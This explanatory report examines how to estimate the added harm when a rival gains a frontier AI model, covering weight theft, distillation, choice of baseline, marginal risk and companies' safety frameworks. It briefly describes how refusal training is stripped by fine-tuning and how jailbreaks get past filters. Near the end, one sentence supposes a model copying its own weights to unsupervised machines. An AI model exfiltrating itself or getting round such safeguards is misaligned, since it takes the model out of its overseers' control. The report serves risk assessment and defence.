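# Judging the harm if a rival gains access to a powerful AI model

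## What it means for a rival to gain access to a model

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models normally decide who may use them and on what terms. A model can still end up with a party its developer did not choose, such as a foreign state, a competing company with weaker safety practices or a criminal group. In risk assessment, any such party counts as a rival, even if it does not compete with the developer for customers. Judging the harm of rival access means estimating how much worse things would go if the rival had the model than if it did not, both in the first weeks and over the following years.

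Developers have to judge this harm when they decide how heavily to guard a model and whether to publish it. The *Risk Report* (2026) from the AI company Anthropic proposed a standard for models that could significantly help people make new and catastrophic biological or chemical weapons. Under this standard, the developer should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Making or rebutting that argument requires some view of what a thief would do with the model and what the thief could have done without it.

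### Weights, inference compute and safeguards

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights repeatedly during training, and afterwards they determine what the model produces in response to a given input. The file contains nearly everything the developer paid for. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

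Someone who copies the file avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only two other things. One is the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which a thief might work out from the file. The other is inference compute, the chips and energy needed to run a trained model. RAND's 2024 estimate of the inference cost for one user was less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A rival needs a data centre to run many thousands of copies at once, so inference compute limits how much a rival can do with a model more than whether it can use the model at all.

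Safeguards limit harmful use of a model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who their users are and monitor for abuse. Most of these safeguards require the developer to run the model. Customers of a hosted model send requests over the internet to machines the developer controls, and receive answers but not the weights. The developer can therefore log or block a request, close the account or replace the model.

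In April 2025, OpenAI returned its GPT-4o model to the previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI had put online for anyone to download. That model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall it.

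Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filters. Refusal training is slightly harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) can do it. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but others have removed these protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a more durable protection. Casper and colleagues found successes with this approach in biology, though one attempt on gpt-oss had no effect. Anthropic removes some of this material from its training data, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated actor with the weights could restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning.

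### Six routes to the capability

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and nobody can reverse the theft, since the thief can store and share copies. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, but not every leak is a theft. In *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026) reported that the US start-up Fireworks AI disclosed in November 2026 that intruders had reached datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers. An incomplete file is unlikely to run as a model, so the case is better evidence that intruders can get to such files than that any rival now has a working copy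 of a stolen model.

A rival with stolen or fraudulent accounts can use a model but doesn't get its weights. The developer's filters still apply, and the developer can end the access as soon as it notices, but the rival keeps any code or advice it has already obtained. Criminals trade in this kind of access. 林 linked the Fireworks intrusion to this trade and cited research from Google's security teams, who put the fraudulent charges at up to $100,000 in a single day.

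In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival that does this gets its own model, which imitates part of what the stronger model can do. Distillation is common and legitimate within a company, but it is illicit when it breaks the owner's terms. US agencies alleged that six China-based firms did this in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026). The owner can cut off the accounts that collect the outputs, but it cannot take back a model that the rival has finished training.

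Methods can leak too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models better, some of which are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A rival that learns such a technique does not immediately get a model to run, and it gains nothing unless it has the chips, data and engineers to apply the technique. If it has them, it can use the technique in every later model it builds. Nobody can undo the leak, but the method loses value once others discover it independently, which may take weeks or years.

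Open-weight release is the only route that the developer takes on purpose. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so a rival gets the same file that a thief would. Websites that host models can take a file down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues noted that motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. Publication also has benefits that theft lacks, such as independent safety research and access for people who could never afford to train such a model.

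Finally, a rival may develop an equally capable model itself. The first developer then has no transfer to reverse. This possibility also matters when judging the other routes, because a rival that would soon have built the model anyway gains less by stealing it. Even a rival that builds its own model may benefit from the first developer's work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own work may speed up other developers, who can study its models for clues and attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business can make money.

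Real cases will often mix these routes. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, the AI security writer Banerjee points out that an attacker who can take the weights has probably taken many of the company's methods too, and that the thief might sell the model to another state. So the first party to obtain a model may not be the one that does the most harm with it.

### Who the rival is and what can go wrong

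A state can usually find the chips to run a stolen model and has reasons to keep quiet about having it. Banerjee thought a government was unlikely to publish a model it had stolen, because being found out would damage its diplomatic relations. A state can therefore be expected to do harm through espionage, weapons work and its own AI research, mostly out of public view.

A competing developer may intend no harm. It wants a better product or a faster research programme, and it already employs people who know how to make full use of a model. The worry is that it may be less careful and release the model, or a successor built using it, to the public with weaker safeguards than the original.

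Criminal groups, which here include terrorists and small teams with a grievance, have the least computing power and the fewest specialists. A model can give them expertise they could not hire. This is why developers pay so much attention to biological and chemical weapons, where a lack of skill has held such groups back.

Types of rival can overlap. A company may act with its government's knowledge, as the US agencies suggested the six Chinese firms did, and a state may pass tools to criminals. RAND avoided this difficulty by sorting break-in operations into five grades by resources and skill, regardless of who is behind them. That works well for designing defences, but estimating the harm after a successful break-in also requires knowing what the intruder wants, and two equally skilled attackers may want very different things.

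The most familiar form of harm is deliberate misuse, in which the rival uses the model to hack a power grid or make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of the safety policies of large AI companies, separates this from inadvertent harm, in which a model does something that nobody asked for. Inadvertent harm becomes more likely when the new holder has removed the monitoring or never had any. For example, a state that means no harm might still suffer such an accident when it uses a stolen model to write software for its own ministries.

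A lasting shift of power is harder to recognise as harm because there may be no single incident that caused it. If a model speeds up research, especially AI research, its holder may gain a lasting military or economic lead. Anthropic lists disruption of the balance of power "both within and between nations" among the possible effects of automated research. People will disagree about whether a given shift is harmful, which they seldom do about a pathogen.

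The harms also differ in timing. A criminal group could misuse a stolen model within days, while a change in the balance of power might take years to show. An assessment that covers only the first few months will miss most of the harm from a shift in power, and one that looks only at the long run may overlook an imminent attack.

### Counterfactual harm

Suppose a sixteen-year-old takes a parent's car keys and goes for a drive. The drive might end in an accident, but how much of that risk comes from taking the keys depends on what other car the teenager could have driven. If a friend would have lent an equally fast car that evening, taking the keys added almost no risk. If the friend's car would have been free only a week later, taking the keys added a week of driving and any lasting consequences of that week. If no other car was available, nearly all the risk comes from taking the keys.

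The counterfactual harm of rival access is the expected harm if the rival gains access to the model, minus the expected harm if it does not. Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability, so a very large harm counts for something even when it is improbable. Estimating the harm without access requires a stated baseline, which is a description of the world in which the rival does not have the model. Much of the disagreement about particular models is about that baseline.

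The harm from a rival gaining access to a model depends on how much better it is than what the rival can already get, but people often assess only how dangerous the model is. Tests of a model's skill at hacking or biology measure what it could do for anyone who held it. A model can do alarmingly well on these tests and still add little harm in a rival's possession if the rival can already download something as good. In other cases, the gap is wide. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be stronger than anything it sold, and had no plans to release it. A thief who took a model like that would have something no customer could buy at the time.

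The other question to set aside is how likely the rival is to gain access. In the example, that depends on where the parents keep the keys. Judging counterfactual harm means assuming the rival has access and asking what follows. A well-guarded model may be unlikely to be stolen but do enormous damage if it is, so a company that reports a "low risk" from theft could mean either that theft is improbable or that its consequences would be mild. These claims need different evidence. Engineers can test the first by attacking the company's systems, but that won't show how much damage a theft would do.

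Uplift is a narrower term that is easily mistaken for counterfactual harm. It means how much more a person or group can do with the model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving some people the model and others only, say, an internet connection, and comparing how they perform on the same task. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of real attacks, and defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". That definition suits people who have already attacked someone. For a rival that has not yet done anything, ability and harm have to be judged separately, because a vaccine laboratory may gain as much ability from a model as a weapons programme does. Uplift leads to harm only when the holder has a reason to misuse it or is careless with it.

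An assessor who wants to estimate the counterfactual harm, and then act on the estimate, has to answer these questions in order:

1. By which route would the rival get the capability, and what exactly would pass to it?
2. What would the rival and everyone else have without that access?
3. What could the rival do with the model that it could not do before?
4. How soon would it have been able to do the same anyway?
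5. What would this particular rival choose to do, and how careful would it be?
6. How much harm does that add, in the first months and in later years?
7. Given the answer, what should the developer or the government do, and what would that cost?

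## Choosing what to compare the harm with

The baseline for counterfactual harm might be a world with no modern AI, one with the models people can already get, or one that also includes the models developers will probably release soon. The same model can look very dangerous against one baseline and almost harmless against another.

### One model against three baselines

Suppose a criminal group tries to shut down water companies' computers, and 2 in 100 attempts would succeed without AI, 11 with the best model it can download today, and 12 with a stolen model. The stolen model raises the success rate by ten percentage points compared with using no AI, but by only one point compared with using the best model already available. If an equally good model will be free to download in six months, the theft adds one point for six months and then nothing, apart from any lasting damage from attacks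 in that time.

The theft makes a one-point difference for the group, although AI of this strength makes a ten-point difference. Both figures are correct, but only the one-point figure measures the counterfactual harm of the theft.

The no-AI baseline is practical because it stays the same from year to year and there are historical records of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates, mostly from historical frequencies and past incidents, how likely and how damaging an attack would be if nobody used large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). It then estimates how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable attackers. It compares a world where attackers get no real benefit from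 AI with one where all of them use it fully. The difference is the effect of AI as a whole, so it is little help in judging the theft of one particular model.

If the baseline is the models already available, it depends on which of them the rival could get. A state with its own AI laboratory has alternatives that a criminal group lacks. A hosted model with filters and account checks is a poor substitute for a stolen copy without them, even if the two score equally well on tests. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a second dangerous model would add nothing to misuse only if attackers knew about the first, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely, because models with different strengths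 can do more harm together than either can alone.

An assessor who includes models expected soon has to forecast when they will become available. If an equivalent model is equally likely to become available in 6 months or in 18, the expected head start is 12 months, and assuming 6 would halve the estimated harm. The head start depends on the rival's lag, which is how long its own best model trails the model in question.

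### How marginal risk entered AI policy

Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline. The idea is older than modern AI. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. In AI, the usual starting point is the framework for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

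Under this framework, an assessor first names a specific threat and who would carry it out, then works out how much of that threat exists without open models and how well current defences cope with it. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For example, a model may write a more convincing phishing email without adding much harm if spam filters would stop the email whoever wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added.

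The framework applies to theft as well as publication, since both require asking what people could do without the file. But its results depend on the baseline, and researchers and companies have chosen different ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of how much a model helps people with biology and hacking typically compare it with information from internet searches. It suggests that comparing the model with other available models could be more useful for judging a particular release. Other assessors compare a model with human performance or with the developer's own previous model.

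*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorted these choices into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which type they used. It recommended that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

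According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and proprietary models.

### How small additions become a large risk

A post-AI baseline, which is the risk from the best model already available, moves every time someone releases a better model. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe is 0.1% without AI, and a developer may release any model that adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the baseline. If the developer releases ten models in turn, each adding 0.4 points, the rule allows every release, but the yearly chance rises to 4.1%.

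| Release | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Added over the previous model | Added over the no-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 3rd | 1.3% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 5th | 2.1% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10th | 4.1% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

Every release passes the test, yet the yearly chance of catastrophe has risen from 0.1% to 4.1%. If it stayed there, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years would be about one in three.

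The developer could also get a dangerous model past this rule by splitting the improvement into smaller steps. A single release that added 1.2 points would fail, but three releases that added 0.4 points each would pass and add the same total. The rule also doesn't limit how fast the risk grows. If three companies took turns publishing models that each added 0.4 points over the best model so far, the total would rise three times as fast without any of them changing its own practice.

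*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warned that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. It was especially critical of a developer that justifies releasing an open-weight model by comparing the model with its own previous open-weight release. The developer created that baseline itself, and nobody can withdraw the earlier release.

Other industries have partly avoided this problem by judging systems against fixed criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most mature safety-critical industries check the risk remaining after safety measures against predefined limits, within a stable baseline. A nuclear plant, for example, has a limit on the total risk it may pose, and that limit doesn't rise when a neighbouring plant opens.

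### When several developers supply the same capability

Marginal risk can also understate the harm when the baseline stays the same. Suppose three developers each publish an equally capable model, and any one of these models would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 4%. Having more than one model doesn't help attackers further, so if any one developer withdrew its model, the chance would still be 4%. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the three models together add three percentage points.

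The three zeros correctly measure what would change if one developer acted alone, but they don't add up to the harm that the developers cause jointly. One way to divide the responsibility is to consider every order in which the developers could have published. Whoever publishes first adds three points and the others add none. Each developer comes first in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution is one point. This method assigns all of the harm, but it doesn't measure how much a single developer could prevent by withdrawing.

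Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

The same reasoning applies to theft. If a state could steal an equally good model from any of three companies, the world benefits little when only one company secures its model, but the state gets no model if all three do.

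The zeros depend on the models being perfect substitutes, and they don't hold for every kind of harm. For example, if each holder of a model has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one of two holders does is almost 2%. A rival that obtains a copy then adds to the risk even if several other parties already have one.

### What companies allow themselves when a competitor is less careful

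A company that judges its risk by comparison with competitors' models may conclude that it can relax its own safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly, in their safety frameworks. These are published policies for handling severe risks from a company's models.

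| Company | Version reviewed | Comparison with other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own added risk would be small |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
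| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust the recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a model as a critical risk only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers a model's uplift beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models |
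| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Only the first three companies explicitly discussed adjusting their safeguards. Microsoft and Amazon described how they would assess a model, and the brief's claim that competitors' models could affect the result is an inference. Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic has since dropped its clause, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

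OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the other system existed, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's old clause required it to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind's clause bears most directly on theft. Guarding a model more heavily achieves little if the public can already download an equally capable one. The company also argued that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, which is the problem in the case of the three developers with equally good models.

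Meta's threshold has the same problem. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company had promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and it could not reduce the risk. But if two companies have equally dangerous models, an attacker without access to one could use the other, so neither model would be at the critical level if the definition were read literally. Williams and colleagues thought it was unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

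To use such a clause properly, a company has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good its safeguards are and whether relaxing its own would raise the total risk. This is hard to find out, partly because companies can be unsure even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the danger threshold for them. A company in that position will be less sure about a competitor's model. It also has a commercial incentive to conclude that it can spend less on safeguards.

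Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards can change what competitors do. One careless company might give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards, and each decision to do so would make the next easier to justify. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Why Anthropic reports two kinds of risk

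Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave a collective action problem as the reason. The previous version had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, which one company could not control by holding itself back. It also worried that a less careful developer would take the lead.

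Under its new policy, Anthropic reports marginal and absolute risk separately. In its first report under the policy, it defined marginal risk as the risk its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the level of risk that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own.

The separation addresses a weakness in the old clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointed out that a company with a strict commitment and an exception for small marginal risks has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small. If it must also publish the absolute figure, it can't make that argument without disclosing the total risk. They were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to see the risk reports as a real gain in transparency. They also noted that Anthropic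 still largely evaluates itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds duties when the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The company must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to promote regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

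*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's review of the August 2026 report, welcomed the coverage of both kinds of risk but criticised the omission of cyberattacks from the main threats. Because the company does not assess harm from cyberattacks, neither figure can include it.

The absolute figure estimates the total harm that would occur if every developer were as careful as Anthropic. If competitors have weaker safeguards, the actual total is higher. The marginal figure doesn't measure the actual total either, so a reader who wants it needs separate evidence about the other developers.

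Under the old clause, the company started from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from a lower level and promises more in certain circumstances. If the company has a clear lead with what it calls a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary.

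"Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic's models may be approaching. In an outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Anthropic can also hold back a release when none of these commitments applies. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

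### Objections to marginal risk as an excuse

Some critics think developers should not use marginal risk to justify dangerous work at all. If a laboratory handled viruses so carelessly that it had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, a second laboratory's being equally careless would hardly excuse it. On this view, developers are treating each other's recklessness as unavoidable when they should be agreeing to stop.

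People in biosecurity are less absolute about this than the example suggests. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk of one more to be fairly low. But strict regulators oversee that work, and people would judge the risk of a new pathogen differently. AI developers have had no comparable oversight, so the comparison gives only limited support to a similar argument about their models.

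The critics also doubt that a developer's marginal risk is small. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If there are three to ten of them, an equal share of the total risk would be between a tenth and a third. When the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is a large risk.

Defenders reply that dividing the harm equally among developers is wrong if the first powerful AI system determines the outcome. Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 50% chance of building such a system, that the first one built has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it is safe, it prevents later ones from doing harm. With a single developer, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A second developer raises it to 15%, and a third to 17.5%. The third adds only 2.5 percentage points, less than half of an equal share, because someone else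 would probably have built the system anyway.

This correction to the arithmetic is fair, but it works less well as a defence of the developers, because the total risk is still 17.5% and all three could remove it by agreeing not to build the system. The calculation also assumes that adding a competitor changes nothing else. More competitors may make each one hurry, and they make an agreement harder to reach and easier to break. If the risks are small and independent, as with accidents at separate laboratories, the contributions nearly add up to the total and equal shares are about right.

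Developers may also say they expect their work to improve the odds of a good outcome overall. That is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence, because a small marginal risk does not establish it.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

These disputes are easier to sort out once it is clear who is deciding what, because a baseline should include only what the decision-maker cannot change. Anthropic includes this condition in its definition of a marginal risk analysis, which takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A government may be able to prevent risks that one company cannot, so the two may need different baselines.

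A company deciding how heavily to guard its weights can't withdraw models that others have published, so it should compare a theft with what the rival could already get and what it would probably have soon. The no-AI baseline would exaggerate the harm, as it did for the criminal group that gained ten points from AI but only one from the theft. If the model is well ahead of anything else the rival can obtain, the two baselines give similar answers and the choice matters less.

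A government deciding whether to regulate the whole industry should estimate the total harm from the industry's models, compared with a world without them or with the situation at a fixed date, rather than take those models as given. Companies negotiating a joint standard should do the same, because they can jointly make changes that no single company can. If a single company's choice would lead others to follow, its estimate should include the effect on those companies.

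For an open-weight release, developers should compare the model both with models already available, to see what this release adds to the risk, and with a fixed baseline, to see how far the whole series of releases has raised it. They should repeat the comparison when circumstances change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts whenever a model's training, tools or release method changes materially.

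A danger threshold needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a team with the model could do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If it had used the latest models instead, each new one would have made the threshold harder to reach by raising the baseline.

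A poor choice of baseline often shows in the wording of a risk assessment. "Low risk" with no stated comparison could mean that the total risk is small or only that other models are just as bad. "Currently available tools" means something different each year, so the risk can appear to fall between two reports just because the comparison date moved. A 2026 assessment that compares a stolen model only with internet search will exaggerate the harm the theft adds if the rival could download a strong model. One that compares it with hosted models will understate the added harm if it ignores the safeguards on those models.

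A claim about future models such as "others will have this soon" could mean six weeks or three years, and the harm done in the meantime could differ greatly. The assessor should say which rival will have the capability, by what date and with what probability, so that someone can later check the forecast.

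## What stolen weights or stolen credentials would let a rival do

Stolen weights give a rival a permanent private copy of a model, while a stolen password or access key works only until the developer notices. The harm either theft adds depends first on what it lets the rival do that it could not do before.

Banerjee listed seven reasons why someone might steal weights and doubted several of them. Private misuse and faster AI research are the most convincing reasons. A thief who hopes to learn the developer's methods or make money from the model would probably be disappointed.

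### Private use without refusals

A developer can monitor how customers use its hosted model, but its safeguards don't work on a private copy run from stolen weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several of these safeguards. Separate AI models read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, while slower monitors search conversations afterwards. The company also pays outsiders to report ways around the filters, and aims to respond to new ones within days or weeks.

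This privacy helps long campaigns the most. Anthropic tells its customers that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers it. The requests in a state espionage campaign can also look harmless individually. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report came to light because the attackers used models that the company hosted. If they had run stolen copies, Anthropic would have had no record of their requests.

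Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that AI could contribute most to biological and similar weapons by helping with slow processes that require repeated interactions. Someone with stolen weights can spend months on such a project without having to keep a fraudulent account open throughout.

A thief can also remove the model's refusals by training it further. This only has to be done once, and other people have done it with fewer than 100 examples. A customer of a hosted model has to find a jailbreak instead, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's testers found that experts need significant effort to discover a jailbreak that works reliably, and that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable.

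Misuse is a believable motive for theft, and Banerjee's examples include mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. But a rival can misuse an open-weight model in the same ways, so the theft adds little to what the rival can do if it could already download a model that is nearly as good.

### A teacher and a research worker

A thief with AI researchers of its own can use the stolen model to train others. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued that Chinese companies could transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already done this with its own model, R1. Smaller models need fewer chips, so the transfer would partly get around US export controls on semiconductors. A thief can produce as much training material as its chips allow, without facing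 account limits or bans.

A stolen model might also do research for the rival. Banerjee saw decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it greatly speeds up AI research, and gave the hypothetical example of one that makes it five times as fast. A lagging country could then catch up with the leader or overtake it. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is a possible target, since Axios reported that the company uses it heavily for coding and generating data.

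A thief who is short of chips would gain less than the full multiplier. Suppose a research project takes ten months, five of staff work and five of waiting for experiments to run. A model that does the staff work five times as fast cuts that part to one month, but the experiments still take five. The project then takes six months, which is about 1.7 times as fast. Chips that run the stolen model also can't be used for experiments, which could make the five months longer.

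### What the file leaves out

The weights file contains little information about the training process that produced it. According to Banerjee, a thief would learn the model's architecture but not much else. RAND noted that to produce such weights independently, a rival would need the chips, training data and improved methods that the developer used. A thief without these would have one good model but would be no better able to train the next one.

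Banerjee allowed for an exception if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, since the thief might then get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A reader replied that current models don't disclose how their developers trained them, and doubted that the training data contains such material. Neither cited a test, so this possibility deserves some weight but not much. A developer can test this by questioning its own model.

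A model's methods can be stolen separately from its weights, and more easily. RAND pointed out that an architecture contains much less information than the weights, that many more people need to know it, and that an engineer can memorize it. An assessor should therefore ask whether the intruder also took documents and code. If so, the rival may have gained a lasting improvement in its own research, which the weights alone would not give it.

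A thief who copies a model does not get the better versions its developer builds later. The thief can retrain the copy for new tasks, but only with its own staff and data. The copy's advantage over publicly available models therefore shrinks as other developers catch up, and it lasts longest if the theft happens well before the model's release. Stealing a model already on sale gives the thief privacy and freedom from safeguards, but little extra ability.

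### How many copies a thief could run

The thief must supply the chips. How far this limits the harm depends on the size of the model and on what the thief wants to do with it, as an illustrative calculation shows. The assumptions are:

- The weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. Anthropic describes its own as "multi-terabyte".
- Each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory and costs $3 an hour to rent.
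- Fifteen chips could just hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so each running copy uses 24 chips.
- Each copy works on 50 tasks at once and produces 50 tokens a second on each.

| Holder | Chips | Running copies | Tasks at once | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small criminal group | 8 | 0 | 0 | $576 |
| Well-funded criminal group | 24 | 1 | 50 | $1,728 |
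| State with one large data centre | 24,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | $1.7 million |

One copy of the model produces 9 million tokens an hour for $72, or 0.8 cents per thousand tokens. RAND's 2024 estimate was under half a cent, so the assumptions are at least plausible.

The results depend on the model's size. If the weights were five times as large, each copy would need 120 chips. The state could then run 10,000 tasks at once, and neither criminal group could run any. But a thief can compress the 2-terabyte model by storing each number less precisely. At half the size, the weights would fit on the small group's eight chips and leave room for a few tasks, though the model would probably lose some quality.

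A criminal group may need to run only fifty tasks at once. A group planning one attack wants an expert adviser and perhaps a few programmers, and a single running copy of the model would provide them. Mass surveillance and replacing the staff of a large laboratory need far more computing power. A shortage of chips therefore limits a state's most ambitious uses more than a small group's worst one. However, a group that rents its chips risks the cloud company noticing and closing the account.

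### Selling or publishing the stolen model

A thief short of chips could instead try to sell public access to the stolen model, but Banerjee thought this would lose money. A state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the data centres and economies of scale. It might do better with an unreleased model that offered the best value on the market, but the victim would then probably release its own best model and undercut the thief. Banerjee conceded that corporate bureaucracy might slow this response.

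Another state might buy the stolen weights, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee expected interest only from countries competing to build the most advanced AI, and doubted that the weights would be worth much to them if open-weight models were just a couple of months behind. That doubt is weaker for a model that is far ahead of open-weight models. The thief also keeps a copy after a sale, so one theft could supply several rivals.

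Activists who think all AI models should be public might steal one in order to publish it. Banerjee considered this very unlikely, since such groups would have to break into a well-defended company, and states with the skill to do it have diplomatic reasons to keep the theft secret. A published model is also easy to trace: the developer can, for example, train in a secret response to a passphrase and later try the phrase on a suspected copy. But publication would give the model to every other rival at once, so an assessor should include this scenario even if its probability is low.

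The seventh possible thief is the model itself, which might copy its own weights to machines where nobody supervises it. No outside party would then choose the model's goals, so this case needs a separate assessment.

### Which thieves developers can stop

An estimate of harm assumes that the theft has happened, but it still depends on the company's security, which helps determine who the rival is. If the company can keep out criminals but not a determined state, an assessor should usually assume that the first holder is a state, which has more chips than criminals do and has reasons for secrecy.

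RAND's study of how to protect weights drew on interviews with 32 people, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists. It proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
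| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable institutions, mostly states, in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

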